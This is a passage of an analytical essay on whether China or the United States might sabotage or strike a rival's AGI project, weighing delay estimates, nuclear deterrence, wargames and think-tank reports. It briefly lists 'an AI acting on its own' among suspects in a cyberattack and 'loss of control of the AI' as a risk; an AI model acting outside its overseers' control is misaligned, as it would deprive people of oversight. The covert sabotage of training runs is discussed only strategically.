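Slow rebuilding has the opposite effect, and events in the Gulf are some reason to expect it. Despite its wealth and experience, AWS still could not say after more than six months when its Bahrain operations would be running again. If an attack also destroyed chips, the owners would have to compete for new ones with every other data centre under construction.

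If American AI used 20 gigawatts in all, a figure chosen purely for illustration, destroying 40 per cent of it would mean disabling eight or nine sites the size of Colossus 2 and keeping them disabled. Sabotage on that scale would be hard to keep secret, and no one would see missile strikes on eight American sites as a limited attack. But if a national project had all its computing power at a single site and no other data centre could take over, f would be close to 1, and a year of rebuilding would delay the project by nearly a year.

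The estimate assumes that progress is proportional to computing power, which probably overstates the American delay at present, because a laboratory that lost 40 per cent of its chips would drop its least promising experiments first. If progress were proportional to the square root of computing power, the same loss would cause a delay of about 2.7 months rather than 4.8. The original assumption should become more accurate as AI takes over research, because chips would then be needed to run the AI researchers as well as their experiments.

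China's progress might also slow, because its laboratories would gain less from distillation if better American models stopped coming. American attacks on Chinese data centres could cancel the rest of the gain.

The loss of Taiwan's chip plants would work more slowly. If American computing power was due to double every year but stayed flat without new chips, the Americans would be about three months behind schedule after one year and nine months after two, again assuming that progress is proportional to computing power. Existing data centres would keep running, and the United States would still have far more of them than China. Cutting off Taiwan's chips is therefore a poor way to stop a project that is a few months from success, and doing so would probably take a war over Taiwan.

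Limited attacks could thus plausibly delay the Americans by a few months. Ordinary bad luck could then wipe out a remaining lead of 2.2 months, so e might be substantial even when the attack doesn't close the gap.

### Why a strike after AGI may come too late

All these estimates assume that AGI does not exist yet. Once it does, destroying the data centre that trained it removes only the means of training the next model. The weights can be copied to other continents within hours, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

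Hendrycks and his co-authors illustrate automated research with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. If an attack destroyed 40 per cent of the chips running them, 6,000 copies would remain. If it destroyed 90 per cent, the remaining 1,000 would still do the work of 100,000 human researchers, and their owners could assign some of them to repair the damage and protect what was left.

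A late attack would still have some effect, because AGI needs chips to be of any use, and turning its ideas into weapons would take factories, tests and time. If the United States had AGI in the ordinary sense, destroying most of its data centres might slow its military gains for years. If it had a superintelligence that had already worked out how to disarm China, an attack probably wouldn't help at all.

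China therefore has less time to act than the nuclear record suggests. In 1964 Washington could expect years between a first Chinese test and an arsenal that threatened the United States. With AGI, an attacker could lose its chance within hours. IAPS expects China to begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before it escalated. But the more automated research sped up American progress, the further China would fall behind during each month of such warnings, so a government that wanted to escalate slowly would have to start early.

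## What an attacker would risk

Even if China's leaders knew how to delay an American AGI project, they might not try, because the United States could destroy their country in response. How well this threat protects the project depends on the size of the attack and on whether American officials could tell who was behind it. China's own nuclear weapons also affect the decision, since they limit what an American AGI could do to China.

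### What a second strike protects

A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to retaliate with devastating force. To help its weapons survive, the United States divides them among silos, bombers and submarines, while Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. Sam Winter-Levy, who has written about AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*, said on the podcast 80,000 Hours that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single submarine might lose many of its cities.

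Fearon says in Kreps and colleagues that nuclear weapons turned conflict between great powers from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, into an auction, where each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite safe from invasion.

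If the Chinese government were considering an attack on American AI, the American arsenal would raise the harm China would expect from attacking, which is k in the simpler test. China's own arsenal lowers L, its loss if the Americans succeed, because a country that can still destroy American cities is hard to coerce. But it also lowers k somewhat, since an American president would hesitate to retaliate heavily against a country that could hit back.

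Strategists call this last effect the stability-instability paradox, in which nuclear weapons make all-out war so dangerous that smaller attacks can start to look safe. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* includes it among the Cold War ideas that still help in thinking about AI. Recent wars fit the paradox. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* notes that Ukraine has struck deep inside Russia, that Iran has fired missiles at Israeli cities, and that India and Pakistan attacked each other in May 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, India even hit infrastructure connected with Pakistan's nuclear weapons. None of the countries attacked responded with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival and had much less to lose than China would in peacetime.

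### Why Fearon doubts that AGI could disarm China

Fearon argues that AGI could remove the protection nuclear weapons provide only by making a disarming first strike reliable or a near-perfect defence possible, and he expects neither. He uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target, so even a very capable AI would have no sound way to estimate the chance of success. Suppose there were 100 targets and the attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each. Its chance of destroying all 100 would be only 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, that chance would rise to 90 per cent, but the attacker could not verify the 99.9 per cent figure beforehand.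 A shared mistake, such as a wrong assumption about Chinese decoys, could also leave many targets intact at once.

Fearon argues that hacking the enemy's command system, which looks easier than finding its submarines, would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them. China could also isolate its command networks more strictly from outside ones and send orders in codes from printed random tables. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to ensure a response.

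A perfect defence is even less likely. A missile from China would arrive in less than 30 minutes, perhaps surrounded by decoys that cost far less than the interceptors sent after them. Winter-Levy said that a planned American shield that might stop North Korea's small arsenal could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Fearon points out that even if a shield worked against missiles, an enemy could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country or send them into ports on underwater drones. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean.

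Many of the countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced AI. China could hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, move its real launchers faster and play recorded submarine noise underwater.

If Fearon is right, AGI might make the United States far richer and better armed, but the country would still be unable to invade China or dictate to it on vital matters. Beijing would then have less reason to attack, and it would be attacking a nuclear power to prevent something it could tolerate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race, is much more pessimistic, largely because it assumes that the loser has no second strike.

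Fearon's standard is a *reliable* disarming strike, but the prospect of a less reliable one may be enough to alarm China. The United States has long considered it worthwhile to limit the damage from a nuclear war, because losing two cities is far less bad than losing 20. If AI let the United States expect to destroy 295 of 300 Chinese weapons, an American president might make threats he would not make today. China could fear those threats long before anyone could guarantee the destruction of all 300.

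Nuclear weapons are also a poor defence against subversion. Fearon has no solution to an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders. He considers universal mind control fanciful, but he expects better propaganda to deepen distrust within societies. A ruling party that mainly feared its own people might see that distrust as a serious threat, so L would not fall to zero even if every Chinese missile were safe.

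### How an AI lead could wear the arsenal down

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) offers the best-developed reply to Fearon's view. Pimpale thinks disarming strikes have been out of reach because of their cost, not because of physical limits. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to a tenth of what it was. The leading country could then afford several huge projects at once, including radar satellites that detect the faint wakes of moving submarines, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A lagging country could build more missiles, but each missile might cost more to build than the leader would spend to counter it.

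Pimpale's own figures cast some doubt on the tenfold saving. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration make up about 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing. His missile defence example needs a hundredfold saving, with the price of an interceptor falling from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold saving would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the $1 million missile it has to stop, before China added any decoys.

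Better analysis of existing intelligence is a more immediate worry than giant projects in space. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might locate every mobile launcher, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds warheads and submarines. This is quite plausible for truck-mounted launchers. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and software that narrowed the search would leave a smaller area to bomb. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose work Fearon relies on, replies that combining so much uncertain data may be beyond any computer. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he also argues that AI could improve deception and act as a "fog of war machine".

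### Where speed and secrecy matter

Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantage arrives faster than the state can adapt, the state is vulnerable for a time. From the 1960s to the 1980s, for example, the US Navy was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The Soviets were slow to respond, though the American advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike.

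Some steps in Fearon's argument would survive very fast or secret progress, and others might not.

| Step in the argument | Does it need slow or visible progress? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike | No |
| Finding every weapon at once may be impossible to compute | No, if Geist is right |
| The defender can hide its forces better | Partly: netting and decoys are quick, new submarines take years |
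| The defender can develop other ways to deliver warheads | Yes |
| The defender knows that it has to respond | Yes: a secret advance gives no warning |
| The attacker needs time to build new weapons | Partly: better analysis of existing data needs no factories |

China would notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors and have years to react, but it might never notice a program that read old satellite images better. A breakthrough can't provoke an attack while it stays secret, but Chinese leaders who know they wouldn't see one may worry about it constantly.

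American caution would slow things down even if the technology did not. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI to have located all of China's nuclear weapons, and would stake American cities on it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to attack the Soviet Union. That restraint is somewhat reassuring to Americans, but Chinese military planners would be unwise to rely on it in the future.

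### Striking before the deterrent is lost

In the most direct warning in Kreps and colleagues, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage says that if a state thought a rival's AI would soon neutralise its nuclear deterrent, the "imperative to strike first" could become overwhelming, even on incomplete information. (He calls such a war preemptive, though it would be preventive.) The Cold War rivals had years to work out mutual deterrence and build confidence in it, whereas AI could change the situation within weeks or months.

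The risk to China would depend on what it attacked. A nuclear attack on the United States would be suicidal, because American submarines could retaliate and an American lead in AI would not weaken them. An attack on the AI project is more plausible. If China expected its nuclear arsenal to lose its value, it would also expect American retaliation to become less restrained, so attacking would be least dangerous while the arsenal could still deter the United States.

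But China has less drastic choices. It can build more launchers and decoys, or keep its missiles ready to fire as soon as its sensors detect an attack. Pimpale thinks a lagging country might also sabotage training runs, while strikes on data centres or researchers would probably start a war. Building more launchers would be the natural first step, because it carries no risk of American retaliation and China is already enlarging its arsenal.

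These precautions have their own dangers. Trucks that drive faster crash more often, and leaders who fear losing contact with their forces may give junior officers the authority to launch. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that states confident in their second strike are less likely to take such risks, including handing nuclear tasks to AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis.

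Fearon would accept much of this. He considers a premeditated first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which two frightened governments are each tempted to strike first. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the winner of the race won't rule the world if AGI leaves deterrence intact, and that if AGI threatens deterrence, states will take great risks to save it, whoever wins.

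### Covert and open attacks

Secrecy can make an otherwise losing attack worthwhile. The attack in the simpler test brought China an expected gain of 18. If American retaliation would inflict a loss of 25, an open cyberattack would be a mistake. But if the Americans had only a one in five chance of identifying the attacker, the expected loss from retaliation would be 5, and the same attack would be worthwhile.

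Mueller, also in Kreps and colleagues, notes that this advantage is limited because attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. No state could bomb American data centres anonymously. Washington could also mistake a conventional missile strike for a nuclear one. The president would have some reason to wait and find out, since American submarines would survive either kind of strike, but China would be risking its existence if he did not wait.

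Retaliation in kind might not deter China either. As Mueller observes, a state that is losing the race could be quite willing to sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy its rival's. Washington would have to threaten something Beijing valued more, and Beijing might not believe Washington would go that far over a spoiled training run.

If Washington is unsure who was responsible, it might also punish the wrong party. The suspects after a cyberattack on an AI laboratory would include Russia, criminals, a commercial rival and an AI acting on its own, and some failures would be engineers' mistakes. In four RAND exercises about a global cyberattack, players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

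A reputation for hasty accusations would also weaken deterrence. If China had a 5 per cent chance of suffering that retaliation even if innocent, attacking would raise its risk only from 5 to 20 per cent, and the added expected harm would be 3.75, not 5. A third country such as Russia might also be glad to see the two AI leaders damage each other, and could try to make its own attack look Chinese.

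### How states have answered cyberattacks

Governments have nearly always answered cyberattacks with measures short of war. After North Korea hacked Sony Pictures in 2014, the United States imposed sanctions. In 2017 Russia's NotPetya malware caused damage around the world that American officials later put at about $10 billion, and the United States responded with sanctions and criminal charges. In 2024 American agencies warned that Chinese hackers had broken into energy and water networks to be ready to disrupt them in a crisis. The United States removed some of the malware and used no force. Israel did bomb a building in Gaza in 2019 that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

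Based on this record, a single cyberattack that spoiled a training run and killed nobody would probably stay below the threshold of war. That is less certain for repeated attacks, or for one that wrecked transformers and left hospitals without electricity. None of the earlier attacks threatened something the American government considered the key to its future power. Declaring AGI a national priority as part of a bid for dominance would give China more reason to attack and Washington more reason to respond harshly.

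The greatest danger is that an attack on AI might look like an attack on nuclear forces. American nuclear command depends on more than 150 systems, and cloud companies serve the armed forces as well as AI laboratories. A hacker targeting only a laboratory's computers might not know what else was connected to them. Winter-Levy warned on 80,000 Hours that anything resembling an intrusion into nuclear command could start a spiral of escalation.

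### From failed sabotage to a crisis

One way that a failed operation could grow into a nuclear crisis runs as follows.

1. Chinese hackers plant code in an American laboratory to spoil a training run, and engineers find it within days. Beijing could stop here by calling off its other operations. Washington could repair the damage and protest in private.
2. The story leaks. American intelligence agencies are fairly sure that China was responsible but can't prove it. The president could wait for better evidence or settle for sanctions. He orders a cyberattack that disables a Chinese data centre.
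3. Beijing could treat the two attacks as even. But its investigators find American software in a network that Chinese missile forces also use. It got there by accident, and Washington could say so if Beijing asked. Beijing instead sends its mobile launchers into hiding and puts its nuclear forces on alert.
4. American satellites see the trucks leave. China means to protect its weapons, but it would make the same move before using them. The United States could leave its own forces alone, trusting in its submarines. It raises their alert level and begins hunting Chinese submarines.
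5. Each government now fears that the other is about to strike. Either could offer to stand down if the other did the same. If neither does, a false alarm could start the war that both were trying to avoid.

People can use each of these pauses only if they have time. Brundage worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another faster than leaders can follow and hotlines are too slow to help. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction.

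Four things have to happen between the sabotage and a nuclear war: the United States discovers the attack and retaliates, China goes on nuclear alert, the United States follows, and one side fires. If each had a 25 per cent chance once the one before it had happened, the risk of nuclear war would be about 0.4 per cent. With nuclear war counted as a loss of 1,000, as before, that adds about 4 to the expected loss from sabotage, well below the gain of 18. At 40 per cent each, the risk would be about 2.6 per cent and the added loss 26. The real chances would differ from step to step, and the last should be by far the smallest. Faster automated responses could still raise the expected loss from sabotage above the gain, but this would protect American projects only if Chinese leaders noticed the change.

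## How likely an attack is, and which side would strike first

With the invented numbers used so far, sabotage can be worth the risk for a country that is losing the race, while a missile strike almost never is. Those numbers don't show how likely either one is, and analysts who have tried to judge that disagree widely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are at the high end, since they expect rivals to sabotage almost any bid for AI dominance, and Burdette and Demelash are at the low end. They disagree less than this suggests, because Hendrycks and his co-authors write mostly about sabotage, and Burdette and Demelash mostly about war. If years of hacking passed without a war, both groups would be roughly right.

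### Burdette and Demelash's estimate

Burdette and Demelash leave the engineering aside. They assume that rapid progress towards AGI continues and ask what it would do to relations between states. Clark quotes the four variables on which, in their view, the pressure to attack depends:

- The expected shift in the balance of power. A government has more reason to attack if it expects a large shift that will leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival.
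- The effectiveness of different kinds of attack.
- The cost of each kind.
- How inevitable conflict with the rival seems. "Conflict" here includes excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger, as well as war.

The expected shift corresponds roughly to r and L in the simpler test, effectiveness to e, and cost to k. Inevitability has no letter, but it makes the cost of attacking seem lower. A Chinese leader who is sure that war with the United States is coming won't count all the losses from that war as a reason not to attack now, since he expects to suffer them sooner or later.

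Burdette and Demelash argue that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these to arrive quickly and last. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to panic. To attack, leaders must also believe that force would prevent their defeat without starting a ruinous general war. China would find it hard to believe both, because an attack small enough to avoid a general war would probably gain it only a few months, and one big enough to stop the American project might well start such a war.

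Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios in which such pressures might lead to war, and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A low probability can still matter. Most governments would spend a great deal to eliminate a 2 per cent chance of war between two nuclear powers, for example.

Their other main conclusion is that war is more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. The retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares preventive attacks instead of preventive wars. This change is useful because an attack can be as small as a hack, so the comparison now covers sabotage too. They still describe only the likelihood of war as "low".

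Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Lily Hoak later wrote *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. One of the six ways is preventive war, and another is that a state with a new military advantage might see an opportunity for aggression. RAND promoted the article by telling readers not to lose sleep. Burdette also co-wrote the earlier work, so the article is not really an independent second opinion.

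### Why the leader might be the attacker

A state that has built AGI when its rival hasn't has a monopoly, and only that state can attack to preserve it. If an American bid for AGI dominance succeeded, that state would be the United States, and the target would be China.

The commitment problem helps explain why a country might not feel safe even after winning the race to AGI. The United States' advantage over China might be largest on the day it got AGI. If China were a year behind, American leaders could expect that advantage to shrink, putting them in the position of Fearon's declining state, which fights while its chances are still good. They would also have fewer doubts than Chinese leaders had earlier, because they would have seen what AGI can do instead of relying on a forecast.

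The leader would probably also have better means of attack, because AGI would give it the most expert hackers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) reviews why publicly known cyber operations have mostly achieved less than strategists hoped, and expects AI to change this mainly by making up for the shortage of expert hackers.

The simpler test shows how these differences might combine. Before anyone had AGI, China had an r of 0.6, an e of 0.3 and an L of 100, for an expected gain of 18. Suppose the United States then gets AGI and China is close behind. The chance that China succeeds might be 0.9, because everybody now knows AGI is possible. With better hackers, the United States might remove half of that chance. Its loss if China succeeded might be only 60, because it would still have its own AGI. Its expected gain is 0.9 × 0.5 × 60, or 27. Sabotage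 with an expected downside of 5 would then leave the United States with a net gain of 22, compared with 13 for China, even though the United States had less to lose. A missile strike with an expected downside of 100 would still leave the United States much worse off. With these made-up numbers, the test gives both of Burdette and Demelash's conclusions.

The nuclear record partly supports the comparison. Israel and the United States already had the bomb when they attacked the nuclear programmes of Iraq, Syria and Iran. States without the bomb have also attacked nuclear sites, but in wars that had already begun.

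The one true nuclear monopoly, America's from 1945 to 1949, is evidence against expecting the leader to strike first, because the United States let the Soviet Union catch up. For much of that time it had few bombs and a war-weary public. American intelligence also thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in 1953, four years later than it did. A country with AGI might likewise not realise how soon its monopoly would end.

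The leader's temptation to attack also depends on it expecting its rival to catch up soon. If automated research let the United States pull further ahead every month, a Chinese AGI that arrived a year later might hardly matter, and Washington could leave it alone.

### What this means for the claim about China

Burdette and Demelash rate the United States as more likely than China to attack, but this doesn't rule out an attack by China. Their comparison would be consistent with, for example, a 3 per cent chance that the United States attacks and a 2 per cent chance that China does. Clark summarises the study as finding that a country is more likely to attack if it is in the lead and believes that the technology is immensely powerful. This is accurate, but such a country may still be unlikely to attack.

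China's best opportunity to strike comes before the United States has AGI, while the United States would be tempted to strike afterwards. China could therefore be more likely to strike first, even if the United States is more likely to strike at some point.

If Chinese leaders expect Washington to attack China's project as soon as the United States has AGI, losing the race would be worse for them, and they would have a stronger reason to sabotage the American project first. An American president could promise not to attack, but the commitment problem would apply to that promise too.

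An American official weighing a bid should therefore consider both the danger that China attacks before the bid succeeds and the danger that the United States succeeds, then attacks China and starts a war. Washington has more control over whether it attacks, but officials who had just spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a lead might attack rather than lose it.

### Washington considers the same question

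American analysts have begun to think about attacking a Chinese AGI project. In *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, Jacob Stokes and his colleagues at CNAS assume a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, but take no position on whether it is coming. They divide the competition into four phases. The table lists their phases, and its other two columns apply the reasoning about monopolies to each one.

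| Phase | Who would have a preventive motive | What would make the attacker hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Both states are pursuing AGI | Whichever expects to lose | Vague forecasts, and time to catch up |
| One state is on the cusp of AGI | The state that is behind | Doubt about how close the rival is, and nuclear retaliation |
| One state has AGI and the other does not | The state with AGI, if it expects the other to catch up | Nuclear retaliation |
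| Both states have AGI | Neither, unless a race to superintelligence follows | Retaliation by a rival that has AGI as well |

CNAS warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. A government could then attack to prevent a monopoly that already existed, or to preserve one that had already ended.

The report's options for stopping China range from quieter measures to bombing, which Stokes considered the most dangerous. CNAS recommends an exercise to work out "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project, but headlines in TechRadar and on china.com made the report sound like a proposal to bomb Chinese data centres.

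Holding an exercise is very different from launching a strike, and officials who take part could reject every option on the list. But the missiles in the headlines did come from the proposal itself. The phrase "when and how" could also lead readers to assume that the United States would intervene, although the exercise would have officials decide whether to intervene at all. The Global Times's angry reply suggests how Beijing might view the exercise itself, especially if news of it leaked without the list of dangers.

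A less noticed but probably more useful CNAS recommendation is that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Being prepared would give Washington less reason to attack. CNAS also describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the two countries (economic growth, influence over information, military capabilities, loss of control of the AI, and political effects at home and abroad) and finds complications and limits in each. A government that took those limits seriously would put a lower value on L.

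The CNAS report is American, so it is weak evidence of what China would do. It does show that respectable analysts in a leading country will list bombing as an option when they imagine being overtaken. Chinese planners may well have a similar list. Governments make many such lists, though, and the US never acted on the Joint Chiefs' 1963 list of ways to stop China from getting the bomb.

### What players did in crisis games

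RAND uses imaginary crises in its "Day After AGI" exercises to explore how officials might behave. Players act as the principals of the National Security Council, who are the president's most senior security advisers, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. According to RAND, the players diagnose the crisis, discuss options that their staffs present and recommend a course of action to the president.

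Rich Girven of RAND wrote that his team had run 52 of these exercises in about a year, using nine scenarios. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Each exercise lasted two hours and had about 13 players, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. The number of simulations has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's page on the series, *"Day After" AGI Games*.

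The most relevant exercise is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for help. The players go from fearing a Chinese monopoly on AGI to possibly having an American one in a single session.

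Smith and colleagues report that players spent much of their time trying to judge whether China's 12-month schedule was realistic and whether the company really had what it claimed. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI gave a lasting first-mover advantage. Many of their proposals, such as capital investment, looser energy regulations and access to sensitive or classified data, would have helped American companies without directly affecting China.

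The players then divided according to their beliefs about AGI. Those who thought it brought a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The size of the advantage they expected also affected how seriously they considered steps that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's, while those who worried most about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Because all the players had read the same briefing, this is decent evidence that beliefs about AGI drive decisions, but only among Americans, since nobody played Xi Jinping.

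Another game supports the opposite conclusion from Burdette and Demelash's. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game typically played by four teams, some representing governments such as China and the United States. Its developers found that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". They also said this concern had been rising over time.

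The two claims conflict less than they seem to. The game's developers observed that laggards sometimes attack, while Burdette and Demelash compared how likely laggards and leaders would be to attack. Players also know that AI will be transformative, because the game assumes it. In reality, a lagging country's government may not believe this, and its disbelief could be the main reason it doesn't attack.

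An article in War on the Rocks gives more general reasons not to infer probabilities from a wargame. Designers usually run a game only a few times and can't control for the players' backgrounds or state of mind. Players also have a strong bias towards action, since they have set aside time to deal with a crisis and want to do something about it, and no one dies if they choose badly.

So few runs would be a problem even without these biases. Suppose that no player recommended a strike in any of six runs, and that the runs were a fair sample of real crises. A true strike rate of 39 per cent would still produce six peaceful runs about one time in 20. A rate of about 6 per cent would produce 52 peaceful runs equally often, and that is still far too high for a crisis between nuclear powers.

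Games are better at revealing how people reason than at predicting events. According to War on the Rocks, much of their value comes from learning how and why players make decisions, which emerges when they discuss the game afterwards. Girven likewise describes the aim of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". An official can learn from Two Moonshots which questions would come up in a crisis, and that the government would have trouble answering them.

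### Why governments might hold back

Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung think a race to AGI would be profoundly dangerous, partly because it would increase the risk of war, so their doubts about preventive war deserve particular attention. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives three reasons for doubt: policymakers may not believe in superintelligence, an attack may not work, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons.

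Disbelief in superintelligence is probably the strongest restraint on a preventive attack today, though it is also the restraint least likely to last. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and few leaders would risk a war over something they doubt will exist. But an American president now talks about it in public, and China's Five-Year Plan mentions AGI.

Rendall and his co-authors think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI programme. Bombing its data centres would do more, but they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an "ostensibly harmless activity". AI differs from the nuclear cases in this respect, because a data centre training a dangerous model looks the same from above as one serving a chatbot. A government that bombed such a data centre would have trouble explaining why, even to its own people.

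They then offer a counterexample to their own argument, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States risked nuclear war because it would not accept a rival's gain in power. The comparison is fair, but it also gives reasons to think an attack is less likely. President Kennedy had photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which were clearly dangerous. Although his advisers discussed air strikes, he chose a naval blockade, which gave Moscow time to back down. If other governments behave as his did, a frightened government would take a serious risk of nuclear war but look for an option short of a strike.

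Rendall and his co-authors expect governments to be readiest to take such a risk if the rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. That evidence would overcome leaders' disbelief, but it might come too late, because the attacker could have only weeks before the rival's AI was able to survive the loss of its data centres. An open strike makes sense only if leaders are convinced while there is still time to act, and that period may be very short or may not exist at all.

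War over Taiwan is a more ordinary danger, and Rendall and his co-authors think that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into one. Such a war could easily destroy data centres and chip plants. It would count as a preventive attack on AGI only if it was started to stop AGI, but a bid for dominance that worsened the tension would still be partly to blame.

AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side might overestimate its own position and enter a confrontation expecting to win. One side might not know, for example, that hackers had already compromised its systems. A war could start from this kind of mistake even if neither side had a preventive motive.

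### Sabotage is likely and open strikes are not

If the United States openly sought AGI dominance and seemed close to success, China would probably attempt covert sabotage. Sabotage is cheap and deniable, and Chinese hackers have already broken into American energy and water networks to prepare for a crisis. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, a result examined in "Whether racing still serves the racer". No case of such sabotage is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred, since good sabotage looks like a failed training run.

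The chance that sabotage delays American AI by six months or more is much lower than the chance that someone tries it. Sulmeyer notes that known cyber operations have mostly disappointed those who hoped for strategic results.

An open Chinese strike on data centres in the United States is unlikely even near the end of the race. China's leaders would have to be convinced that AGI was decisive, that they were about to lose, that quieter methods had failed, that missiles would delay the United States long enough, and that the American response would be less bad for them than losing. An open American strike on China is also unlikely, though perhaps somewhat less so once the United States has AGI, because American leaders might then think they could limit the retaliation. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, gives good reasons to think they would be wrong.

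Both judgements depend heavily on what leaders believe. Delaney's analysis for IAPS separates the claim that China will expect to lose nearly all its power from the claim that it will then attack. The same separation gives a simple formula:

P = b × a₁ + (1 − b) × a₀

where

- P is the chance that China attacks;
- b is the chance that its leaders believe an American AGI would leave them powerless;
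- a₁ is the chance that they attack if they believe this;
- a₀ is the chance that they attack if they don't.

Suppose that a₁ is 70 per cent and a₀ is 10 per cent for covert sabotage, and that they are 5 per cent and 0.1 per cent for an open strike. These are guesses about a late stage of an American bid, and another analyst could reasonably halve or double most of them.

| Chance that leaders believe (b) | Attempted sabotage | Open strike |
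|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 22 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 52 per cent | 3.5 per cent |

The lower value of b is a guess for leaders who think about AGI as China's seem to now, and the higher one is Delaney's estimate for a world in which only the United States has superintelligence. Moving from the lower value to the higher one more than doubles the risk of sabotage and more than triples the risk of a strike. In the top row, over a third of the sabotage risk comes from leaders who don't think AGI would leave them powerless, but who might still want to slow a competitor or annoy an enemy. These leaders account for less than a tenth of the strike risk, because hardly anyone would fire missiles at the United States over a technology they considered merely useful.

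The bid would cause only part of these risks. Without it, American companies might still get close to AGI, and Chinese leaders might still become frightened. If the bid raised b from 60 to 70 per cent and changed nothing else, it would add 6 percentage points to the risk of sabotage and about half a point to the risk of a strike. It would add more if it also made frightened leaders more willing to attack, for instance by persuading them that Washington would never share what it had built.

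## Ways to lower the risk of attack

In the simpler test, China attacks when r × e × L is greater than k. The United States can discourage an attack by making it less effective (a lower e), by making China lose more by attacking (a higher k) or by giving China less to fear from an American success (a lower L). In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the possible measures in much the same way, into "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond", and "reassure and reward".

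Protection, reassurance or threats would each have to achieve a lot if used alone. With the illustrative numbers used earlier (r = 0.6, e = 0.3, L = 100), covert sabotage brought China an expected gain of 18 at a cost (k) of 5. To make sabotage not worthwhile, the Americans would have to cut e to about 0.08 through protection, bring L below 28 through reassurance, or more than triple k through threats. Three modest changes together would also be enough. If e is 0.2, L is 60 and k is 8, the expected gain is only 7.2, which is less than the cost. Mueller also expects governments to mix the strategies, though he warns that some measures undo others.

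### Making attacks fail

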